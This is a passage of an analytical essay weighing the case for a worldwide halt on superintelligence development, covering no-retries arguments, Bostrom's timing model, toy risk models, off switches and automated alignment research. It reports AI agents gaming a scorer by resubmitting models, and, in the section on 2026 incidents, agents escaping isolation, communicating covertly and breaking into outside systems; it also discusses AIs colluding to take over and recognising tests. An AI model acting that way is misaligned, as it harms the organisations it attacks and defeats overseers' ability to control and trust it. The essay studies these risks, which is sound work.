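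*What happens after we stop AI* argues that nobody needs to settle these questions before a halt, just as people put out a house fire before deciding whether to go on living there. That is a good reply to anyone who wants a complete plan before taking any action. But putting out a fire takes hours and the owner gives up little, whereas governments might have to enforce a halt for decades, so they are likely to ask beforehand what would allow them to end it.

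Without a clear test for ending it, a temporary halt might become permanent. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) thinks this danger is greatest under a tightly enforced worldwide ban, because development could not continue in any country. He compares the decision to resume to that of a swimmer who sincerely intends to enter cold water but may still decide "not today" each time. Governments could set fixed review dates, but they would still need a test to apply at each review.

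### Research without new models

One critic argued in 2023 that a pause would damage the research it was meant to help. Researchers improve AI systems by watching them misbehave and correcting them, and during a pause they could do this only with models no more powerful than GPT-4, which the critic thought was already fairly well aligned. The critic pointed out that before GPT-3 in 2020, alignment researchers had nothing like a general intelligence to study, so they relied on theory and small experiments. Much of that work, including MIRI's, led nowhere. Another long period without new models might again let false ideas go unchallenged.

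MIRI cannot easily dismiss this history, since the failure of its own research is one reason it expects alignment to take so long. But if a halt began now, researchers would have far better models than they had in 2020 or 2023. The agreements MIRI proposes would let them keep using those models, so they would lose only the chance to study more capable ones.

Yudkowsky and Soares also warn in a footnote that researchers studying existing language models might learn how to build much more efficient AIs long before they understood enough to align them. The research that a halt is meant to allow could therefore help someone violate it.

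The 2023 critic also warned of an overhang, a stock of unused computing power that developers could suddenly use when a pause ended. From 2006 to 2021, the computing power a given sum could buy doubled about every two and a half years. At that rate, it would grow 16-fold in ten years and 256-fold in twenty. If governments then lifted every limit at once, developers could jump to much larger models without learning from models of intermediate size.

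MIRI's agreements would reduce the overhang by restricting research on better AI chips, and the November version would also let governments limit chip production. Governments could also end the halt gradually. If they tripled the ceiling of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP every year, the largest legal training run would match the largest runs of 2025 after 5.7 years. A gradual end would work only if the halt ended by agreement, because if it collapsed, countries would have every reason to use all their chips immediately. The overhang is therefore a stronger objection to a fragile halt than to a stable one, and it matters most to people who, like Collier, expect gradual progress to make AI safer.

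Some people who share MIRI's concern would rather slow development than stop it. In July 2026, according to Axios' *First look* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, Thomas Larsen and four co-authors proposed spreading the development of superintelligence over many years, "maybe a decade or so". They would also require more openness from AI laboratories and divide power among more companies and countries. Kokotajlo and Larsen had earlier written *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of a rapid race to superintelligence. Under their new plan, researchers would keep getting new models to study, but someone would have to judge whether each step was safe. A decade is also much shorter than the 30 years that Yudkowsky thought alignment might need.

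### AI systems as alignment researchers

People might need less time if AI systems could do the research. The best evidence that they can do some of it comes from *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026). In that study, teams of five AI agents, all running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, worked on ten kinds of misbehaviour in small language models, including deception, agreeing with users' false beliefs, and obeying disguised harmful requests.

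Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method and applied it to a small model for about half an hour on one chip. A separate program scored the result, and the agent kept trying for up to 48 hours. The agents could not see the test questions or train the small model to copy a stronger one. For all ten problems, the leading method also improved the model's score on a test the agents had not targeted. The selected methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

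Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced safety researchers for ideas, giving each up to eight hours. Their ideas covered seven of the ten problems, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on each of those seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favours the agents, because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' score was the best of about 150 attempts. Still, an agent cost about $4 an hour to run, and the researchers were paid $150.

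In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training examples for an unfinished version of Opus 4.8, a slightly stronger model. After about 60 hours, that version scored 65 per cent in an automated audit of its behaviour, compared with 72 per cent for the version Anthropic released. This is a small example of how MacAskill and others hope each generation of AI will help to align the next.

MIRI answers that AIs can learn to solve a problem only if somebody can recognise a good solution. Yudkowsky and Soares write that alignment of a superintelligence has no such "ground truth", so people could neither train an AI directly to do the work nor check what it proposed. Like Barnett and Scher, they also worry that an AI able to do this work would itself be dangerous. The results of Chen and colleagues do not contradict the first argument, because the researchers deliberately chose problems that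 existing tests could measure. They warn that their results may not apply to research that is hard to supervise. They also caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, usually by resubmitting the same model in the hope of getting a higher score by chance.

Researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute share part of MIRI's doubt. Their paper *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that automated research could produce a convincing but false assurance of safety even if no AI was trying to sabotage it. Developers train AIs to produce work that people approve of, so the remaining errors tend to be the ones people miss. AIs also make mistakes that no human would make. For example, an AI might name a file "scheming_test" and so reveal to the model being tested that it was in a test.

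Combining the evidence is difficult too. Suppose a dangerous AI has a 20 per cent chance of passing each of five tests. If the tests are independent, it has only a 0.03 per cent chance of passing them all. But suppose all five rely on one assumption that has a 5 per cent chance of being wrong, and a dangerous AI would pass every test if that assumption were wrong. The chance of passing all five is then more than 5 per cent, over 150 times as high. Research done by copies of one AI is especially likely to share such assumptions.

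In most sciences, later work exposes errors, but Bowkis and colleagues write that alignment lacks safe ways to learn from failure. AIs would therefore have to do the hardest parts of alignment research reliably "the first time". This is close to MIRI's no-retries claim, though they call for research on how to train and supervise AIs for such work.

A halt would still allow that research. Half an hour on the chip Chen and colleagues used, which is about as fast as an H100, uses at most 1.8 × 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP. Even 1,600 such runs would total less than 3 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP, below the level at which MIRI's agreements require a report for a single run. Researchers could keep using existing AIs for this kind of experiment for years, and people would have time to check the results. If the AIs proved useful, the halt could be shorter.

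### The cost to people now alive

About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. Bostrom argues that an aligned superintelligence might cure their diseases and reverse ageing, so delaying it also causes deaths. He compares AI development to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease and rejects the comparison with Russian roulette.

In his simplest model, people live another 40 years on average without superintelligence, and another 1,400 if it is built and doesn't kill them. The 1,400 figure assumes they would always have the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. If building superintelligence kills everyone with probability *x*, it raises life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, so the gamble is worth taking at any risk below 97 per cent. If survivors would live only another 60 years, the limit falls to 33 per cent.

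Bostrom then asks how long to wait if safety research gradually lowers the risk. Let *p* be the risk at the start, *r* the rate at which it falls, and *m*<sub>0</sub> and *m*<sub>1</sub> the yearly death rates before and after superintelligence, 1/40 and 1/1,400. The best waiting time is (1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m*<sub>0</sub> + *r*)/(*m*<sub>0</sub> − *m*<sub>1</sub>)], or zero if that is negative. The formula gives these results:

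| Risk at the start | Yearly fall in the risk | Best wait | Risk when people go ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | None | 10% |
| 50% | 10% | 9 years | 19% |
| 95% | 10% | 15 years | 19% |
| 95% | 5% | 21 years | 32% |
| 95% | 1% | 31 years | 69% |

In Bostrom's model, someone who shares MIRI's pessimism should wait for decades if safety research is slow, even when counting only the interests of people now alive. But they should then go ahead at a risk that MIRI would find appalling. The model gives less support to the November agreement's argument, because someone who starts from a 10 per cent risk should not wait at all unless safety research is very fast. Bostrom's other models include adjustments such as giving less weight to distant years of life, but in most of them the best delay is still fairly short.

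These results depend on leaving out future generations. Bostrom left them out deliberately, and he stresses in the post introducing *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that a full answer would need to include other considerations. He had shown in 2003 that counting possible future people can make even a very long delay worthwhile if it lowers the risk of extinction. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* finds a strong case for well-coordinated restraint, even though delay might harm people now alive, and especially for building the ability to stop if stronger evidence of danger appears.

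Bostrom's model also implies that older people should be more willing to take the risk, since they have less time to wait. Häggström, a 58-year-old critic of Bostrom's paper, does not feel that way. In *Full speed ahead* he calls the case for speeding up abhorrent in present circumstances, and worries that AI will kill him before he reaches 65.

Fewer people would die during a halt if medicine improved in the meantime. Bostrom calculates that if people became confident that ageing would slow by 90 per cent within five years, waiting 50 years would be no more deadly than waiting less than ten years is now. MIRI's agreements would allow specialised medical AI, but nobody knows whether it could slow ageing nearly that much.

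### Pausing late instead of early

Bostrom advises moving quickly until developers have a system capable of becoming a superintelligence, then pausing for a few months or years before deploying it fully. He expects safety research to advance fastest then, because researchers could examine the actual system and use it in their work. They could also test it repeatedly and deploy it sooner if it passed.

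This advice assumes that people can safely keep such a system in a laboratory while they study it. But the first critical try might come when developers first run the system, before the pause begins. In Bostrom's model of testing, a system with a 95 per cent chance of causing catastrophe fails each test 95 per cent of the time, but a misaligned system that understood the tests might pass every one.

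A late pause might also be harder to enforce. *Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP* points out that by then one person in a garage with the latest model might be able to do research that once needed a team of specialists. Governments would have many more people to watch and less time to find them.

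## Whether a halt follows from the absence of retries

In Bostrom's model a failed attempt kills everyone, as it does in MIRI's argument, yet he advises people to build quickly and pause late. So a person can accept that there are no retries and still reject a halt. Yudkowsky and his colleagues reached the halt by adding further premises, which changed over the years:

| Text | Demand | Main premises added to no retries |
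|---|---|---|
| *AGI Ruin*, June 2022 | None | Present methods would fail, and nobody can stop every developer |
| TIME, March 2023 | Indefinite worldwide moratorium | Present methods would kill everyone; safety may take 30 years; laboratories cannot stop by themselves |
| MIRI, January and May 2024 | Halt, with an off switch as the smaller request | Alignment will not come in time; governments have begun to listen |
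| Barnett and Scher, May 2025 | Off switch first, then a halt | Every other strategy carries an unacceptable risk |
| Book and draft treaty, September 2025 | Long worldwide ban, backed by force | One violator anywhere could kill everyone; nobody knows which advance would be fatal |
| Scher and colleagues, November 2025 | Halt led by the United States and China | Even a 10 per cent risk is too high; inspectors can check compliance |

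Between the TIME article and the November agreement, the probability of failure that the argument needed fell from near-certainty to 10 per cent, while the demand hardly changed. A smaller danger justifies less sacrifice, so the November argument depends more on a halt being workable and worth the sacrifice.

### The full argument

Written out in full, the case for a halt has seven premises:

1. People get one attempt at aligning a superintelligence, because a failure leaves nobody to try again.
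2. An attempt with present methods would probably fail.
3. Researchers will not be ready before somebody builds a superintelligence, unless something delays the building.
4. A misaligned superintelligence would kill everyone whoever built it, so a halt has to cover every country.
5. Governments can make a halt hold for long enough.
6. Waiting would improve the odds of success.
7. The costs of a halt are smaller than the risk it removes.

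If all seven premises are true, governments should stop work towards superintelligence until an attempt is likely enough to succeed. Most critics reject only one or two of them. MacAskill doubts alignment work will fall short, the semi-outsider reviewer doubts a treaty could hold, and Bostrom thinks a long delay costs too many lives.

MIRI wrote in *The Problem* that it would be "moderately surprised" if AI more capable than any human were still two decades away, and Yudkowsky had guessed that safety work could take 30 years. On the need to include every country, Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States and China stopped but did not enforce the halt elsewhere, the next closest developer would probably catch up with them in a couple of years.

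MIRI's pessimism about alignment research both supports and weakens its case for a halt. If research is slow, researchers are less likely to be ready in time, but each year of waiting also improves the odds less. Yudkowsky wrote in TIME that humanity was not on track to be "significantly readier in the foreseeable future". If that stayed true during a halt, people would gain years of life but be little better prepared to attempt alignment when it ended. MIRI needs research to go better during a halt than it has so far, which is one reason its leaders hope for more intelligent researchers.

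If someone gives each of the seven premises an 80 per cent chance of being true, assuming the ones before it are, the chance that all seven are true is 0.8<sup>7</sup>, or about 21 per cent. That is the same figure that counted against a US national project with seven ways to fail. It would be a poor basis for certainty, but it does not refute the case for a halt, because a policy that will probably fail can still be worth trying if success would prevent a large enough loss.

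### What the single attempt contributes

Suppose each attempt at a task fails with probability 0.5, regardless of earlier results. The chance that ten attempts all fail is 0.5<sup>10</sup>, or about 0.1 per cent, while a single attempt fails 50 per cent of the time. To be as safe as the series of ten, a single attempt would need a failure rate about 500 times lower. The failure rate therefore matters much more when there are no retries, but the absence of retries is not evidence of what that rate is.

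*On “first critical tries” in AI alignment*, by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, gives two examples of actions that allow no second try if they go wrong, but are very unlikely to go wrong. In the first, a person buys a bottle of water and takes a sip. If the water contains a deadly poison, the buyer will not learn from the mistake, but nobody worries about this because poison is so unlikely. In the second, the whole species is at stake. Scientists do a small experiment near a supervolcano, and all the evidence suggests that it will not cause an eruption.

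Carlsmith also notes that people sometimes get difficult engineering right the first time, as with the moon landing. They can do this by practising in safer conditions that resemble the real ones closely enough to teach them what they need. He thinks much of the worry about AI is that such practice may not be possible, and he distinguishes this worry from the claim that there is only one attempt.

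MIRI claims that AI developers will get only one attempt and forecasts that it will likely fail. Because these developers depend on trial and error, having only one trial hurts them more than it would hurt engineers with a reliable theory. That is a good reason to expect a higher failure rate in AI than in rocketry. But it depends on how developers work, and people who think current methods will carry over to stronger AI can agree that there is only one attempt without accepting the forecast.

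One success would not necessarily end the danger either, since developers might then build a more powerful AI that could also take over. If people had to get ten systems right, and each had an independent 5 per cent chance of a fatal failure, the chance of at least one fatal failure would be 1 − 0.95<sup>10</sup>, or about 40 per cent. An aligned superintelligence might help to align or prevent its successors. If it did not, a regulator deciding whether to end a halt would have to consider the risk from the whole series of systems as well as from the first.

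### A toy model of the gain from a halt

A toy model can combine the danger with the prospects of a halt. Let *p* be the risk of losing everything if development continues now, *q* the risk if people make the attempt after waiting, *h* the chance that the halt holds for long enough, and *c* the risk of an equally bad outcome that the halt itself adds, for instance by provoking a war. Without a halt the risk is *p*. With one, it is *h* × *q* + (1 − *h*) × *p* + *c*, assuming that the risk returns to *p* if the halt collapses. The net gain is the difference between the two:

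*h*(*p* − *q*) − *c*

The values below are illustrations, not estimates:

| Case | *p* | *q* | *h* | *c* | Net gain | Halt breaks even when *h* is |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-certain failure, fragile halt | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.2 | 0.02 | +0.07 | 0.04 |
| 10 per cent risk, fragile halt | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.02 | −0.01 | 0.40 |
| 10 per cent risk, firmer halt, better research | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.5 | 0.02 | +0.02 | 0.25 |

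Someone who shares MIRI's forecast should want a halt even if it would collapse four times out of five. This helps explain why Bourgon pursued a policy that he thought very unlikely to save humanity. If the risk from AI is 10 per cent, the same halt does slightly more harm than good. A halt is then worthwhile only if it is more likely to hold or if researchers use the time better.

Scher and colleagues write that a 10 per cent chance of extinction "is unacceptable". Many people would agree, but a remedy for an unacceptable risk can still increase that risk. The November argument therefore needs good answers about enforcement and research, whereas an argument from near-certain extinction can succeed even with weak answers.

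The no-retries claim enters the model through *p*. If people could make ten independent attempts, each with a 50% chance of failing, *p* would be only about 0.001. A perfect halt could then remove a risk of at most 0.001, so it would be foolish to add a risk of 0.02 to get it.

Slow research also reduces the gain. If waiting lowered the risk from 0.95 to only 0.70, a halt with a 20 per cent chance of holding would give a net gain of 0.03 instead of 0.07.

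The model leaves out the length of the halt. If a halt lasted a decade and then collapsed, the model would omit both the extra years people lived and the deaths that better medicine might have prevented in that decade. It also assumes that a collapse returns the world to its starting point, but research could have lowered the risk by then, or a reckless secret project could have raised it.

The value of *h* also depends on the other values. It falls each year if better algorithms make violations easier, and it rises if governments take the danger seriously. Governments that believed the risk was 95 per cent would probably enforce a halt much more strictly than governments that believed it was 10 per cent, so the difference between the two cases may be larger than in the table. Leaders might also end a halt on purpose. Scher and colleagues expect that leaders may have to weigh the risk of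 a secret project against the risk of cancelling the agreement and building a superintelligence themselves.

The model's largest omission is that it compares a halt only with the present course. In MIRI's 2024 communications strategy, Duleba wrote that "nothing less" than a worldwide shutdown would prevent misaligned AI from destroying humanity (MIRI). The seven premises don't support a claim that strong, because a halt could be better than the present course but worse than some other policy.

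### Other policies for a world without retries

An off switch is the alternative closest to MIRI's own position. MIRI's briefing on extinction risk (2024) describes how governments would build one. They would identify the relevant companies and agencies, track the hardware, confine advanced AI work to a limited number of secure, monitored sites, and then agree on plans and a chain of command for a shutdown. Barnett and Scher add that the switch could have several levels, letting governments stop some kinds of AI work and not others, or stop for different lengths of time.

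It is possible to support the off switch without supporting the halt. The blog post *Comments on MIRI's The Problem* (2025) strongly agreed that governments should make the off switch a priority, but somewhat disagreed with MIRI's advice to halt for a long time.

The toy model shows why that position can be reasonable. Suppose a 10 per cent risk is an average of two possibilities: a one-in-ten chance that alignment is very hard and the risk is 91 per cent, and a nine-in-ten chance that it is easy and the risk is 1 per cent. Suppose also that waiting halves the risk in either case, and that *h* is 0.2 and *c* is 0.02. A government that halts without knowing which case it is in has a net gain of −0.01. A government that could find out first, and halted only if alignment was hard, would have a net gain of about +0.007, because it would usually avoid a halt it did not need.

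This gain disappears if the government finds out too late. MIRI concedes in the briefing that an off switch can prevent extinction only if it "has sufficient reach and is actually used" in time.

Under a conditional pause, governments would let development continue until a test revealed a dangerous ability, which would automatically trigger a halt. Suppose the test catches four out of five dangerous systems and passes every safe one. If each new system has a 10 per cent chance of being dangerous, the first one to pass has only about a 2 per cent chance of being dangerous. If each has a 95 per cent chance, and developers keep building new ones until one passes, that one has a 79 per cent chance of being dangerous, or 0.19 / (0.19 + 0.05). So the test would greatly help someone with moderate fears but be nearly worthless on MIRI's assumptions. It would also become less reliable if dangerous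 AIs learned to recognise it.

Scher and colleagues object that waiting makes a later pause harder as well as riskier. Chips spread to more owners each year, and governments that come to see AI as strategically important may build secret facilities, which probably did not exist on a large scale in 2025. The halt they propose is also conditional, but development stays stopped by default until certain conditions are met. These might include an alignment field with years of successful work behind it, a consensus that its methods work, and a single development project monitored worldwide.

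The third possibility, which Kraus suggested, is to keep advancing slowly under close supervision, so that each generation of AI helps make the next one safer. In the online discussion of MIRI's *The Problem*, someone asked whether the conclusion would change if people had three years to work with AIs of nearly human ability. A critic answered that a takeover would then look "3x less likely".

That could change the policy a great deal. A threefold cut would lower a 95 per cent risk to 32 per cent, while a halt with a 20 per cent chance of holding would lower it only to 88 per cent, using the values in the first row of the table. But if slow progress lowered the risk only to 90 per cent, as someone with MIRI's doubts about early lessons might expect, the halt would still be slightly better. The choice depends on how much people can learn from AIs that are just short of dangerous, which can't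 be determined from the absence of retries.

A slow advance may also be easier to agree on. In *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*, written in July 2026, Scott Alexander welcomed a letter supporting a slowdown as "a major landmark". He thought it partly put the leading AI companies and pause advocates on the same side. But agreeing to slow down is still far from agreeing on who may order a stop, and a supervisor without that power could not stop developers from approaching the first critical try.

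### Whether there must be a first critical try

Carlsmith also makes the most careful challenge to the idea of one sharply defined attempt. He ties the first critical try to the moment when AI gains what he calls a decisive strategic advantage over humanity, meaning that it could kill or disempower everyone if it tried. People depend on an AI's motives only once it has this power. If no AI ever gets it, the first critical try never comes, even in a world full of AIs more capable than people.

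Carlsmith distinguishes several ways in which AIs could have the power to take over. In the case most stories describe, a single AI could do it alone. He does not think this is inevitable, and he wants people to work to prevent it. They could spread power among many people and AIs and keep improving their defences, so that the rest of the world could always resist any one system. This would be difficult if one AI could copy or improve itself very quickly.

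A group of AIs might instead be able to take over by acting together. This is harder to prevent, because people would probably rely on some AIs to restrain others. Defending a network against a superintelligent hacker, for example, might take a superintelligent defender, and the two together might be able to defeat everyone else. People could reduce the danger by using AIs without goals of their own, relying on tools they can verify, or denying AIs private channels for planning. Carlsmith thinks such measures may work for AIs somewhat more capable than people but doubts they would restrain far more capable ones.

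AIs might also disempower people without a shared plan. During a war, many AIs might separately see a good chance to seize power, or one AI's revolt might encourage others to join. If two revolts came six months apart, people might recover from the first before the second began, but they might not if the revolts came within days of each other.

Carlsmith concludes that if development continues unabated, some group of AIs will probably be able to take over eventually. His challenge therefore leaves the first critical try in place, but changes what failure requires. If a takeover needed five AIs to cooperate, and each had an independent 50 per cent chance of being willing, all five would be willing only about 3 per cent of the time. If all five were copies of one model with the same flaw, the figure would be 50 per cent. The case for relying on many AIs to restrain each other therefore depends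 on evidence that they would not fail together.

### The contained incidents of 2026

Some evidence on that question came in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing internally got around the controls meant to isolate them and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026) reports that she and other outside investigators found about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately but had discovered a way to communicate. Around 700 of them took part in the attack. The Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that Anthropic found several of its own models had broken into three organisations from environments that were supposed to be sealed.

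People who expect to learn from failures as AI improves can point out that these failures were recoverable. The damage seems to have been limited, and the Center for AI Safety reported that OpenAI responded by monitoring its agents more closely, tightening security, slowing its research and delaying a new model. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, took the incident as proof that safety "will be solved in the open", with AI available to defenders everywhere.

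Others denied that the agents had rebelled. In Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack*, Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, says that words such as "rogue" confuse autonomy with a faulty reward for a task that people had assigned. If she is right, developers can look for the fault and correct it. But the behaviour could still be harmful, because a faulty reward can give an AI a goal that its makers did not intend. OpenAI wrote in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the models' actions were "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks".

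Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety company Apollo Research, called the attack "clear evidence that the world currently doesn't know how to build these systems safely", according to CBS News' *The OpenAI-Hugging Face hack was just the beginning, experts say*. Cotra called it a major warning shot and feared that it might be the last one people get. 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* argues that the attack has still not received the attention it deserves.

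The way people discovered these events supports some of that worry. Hugging Face detected the intrusion before OpenAI knew that its own models were responsible. Researchers later found another message board, with roughly 18,000 messages, that OpenAI agents had been using since May. People can learn from a failure only after they notice it, and here they sometimes took months to notice, even though these agents were far from superintelligent.

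Yudkowsky and Soares had discussed such warnings a year earlier in *Will there be warning shots?*, an August 2025 page on the book's website. They compare AI developers with NASA after the fire that killed the crew of Apollo 1 in 1967. NASA's engineers understood their spacecraft well enough to trace the probable cause to damaged wiring near a leaking coolant line, and six of the seven later missions meant to land on the moon succeeded. Yudkowsky and Soares write that when an AI misbehaves, its developers retrain it until the behaviour becomes rare, without finding out what went wrong inside it. They liken these developers to alchemists who see their colleagues go mad but do not know that mercury is the poison.

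By that standard, the response to the 2026 incidents was mixed. The investigators learned much about what the agents were trying to do, so they were better placed than the alchemists. But the new monitoring and security measures mainly make it harder for an AI to act on bad goals. They do not show how to give an AI good goals, and they would not make an AI that could defeat them any safer.

Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that a superintelligence would give no warning, since it would not make clumsy mistakes that let people stop it. Any disaster that people survive will therefore tend to involve a weaker AI, whose particular defects companies can blame. They note that the Covid pandemic did not lead governments to ban research that makes viruses more dangerous, even though many scientists thought a laboratory leak was possible.

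The incidents are weak evidence about whether there will be a first critical try, because both MIRI and its critics expect people to survive the failures of weak AIs. They are better evidence about the present failure rate, since a leading company lost control of AIs it was testing for dangerous skills. They also weaken the hope that separate AIs will restrain each other, at least when they are built and trained alike. But OpenAI slowed down without first suffering a disaster, which gives some support to people who expect warnings to change what developers do.

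### Tyranny and other lasting losses

People might be unable to reverse outcomes other than extinction. Scher and colleagues also fear that a few people with an obedient superintelligence could make their rule permanent. The no-retries claim doesn't depend on everyone dying, so the same argument applies to tyranny to the extent that it would last.

An ordinary dictatorship would not prevent a retry forever. A regime with a 1 per cent chance of collapsing each year would have an 87 per cent chance of falling within 200 years, and its subjects' descendants could then start again. The argument applies only if AI removes the usual causes of a regime's fall, such as the ruler's death, a mutiny or economic failure. A superintelligence that never ages and obeys one person could plausibly do that, but nobody has seen such a regime.

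Given this danger, people would have to use a halt to decide who may control a superintelligence as well as how to align one. Suppose waiting lowered the risk of failed alignment from 95 per cent to 10, and an aligned superintelligence had a 10 per cent chance of leading to permanent tyranny. The total risk after waiting would be 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.10, or 19 per cent. Alignment research alone could not reduce the 9 per cent risk of tyranny, because tyranny of this kind requires an AI that does what its owner wants.

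The same reasoning counts against a halt, since governments could abuse the powers they would need to enforce it. In the toy model, this danger is part of *c*. If *c* rose from 0.02 to 0.05, the net gain for someone who thought failure nearly certain would fall from 0.07 to 0.04. For someone who put the risk at 10 per cent and expected a firmer halt, the gain would fall from 0.02 to −0.01.

Barnett and Scher think governments can keep this danger fairly low by building the off switch together and early, under a treaty that gives every member the same duties. They consider it much riskier for one country to win the race and impose a halt on everyone else, because nobody could hold that country to any rules. A treaty with shared inspections does seem less likely to end in tyranny than a monopoly held by the winner, though the November agreement would give two governments most of the power.

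A government that halts too soon can usually resume development later, but nobody can undo a fatal attempt. This difference is the strongest reason the absence of retries gives for a halt, because it favours waiting even when people are unsure how hard alignment is. It holds only while people can still end the halt, and a regime that used the halt to make itself permanent would prevent them from doing so.
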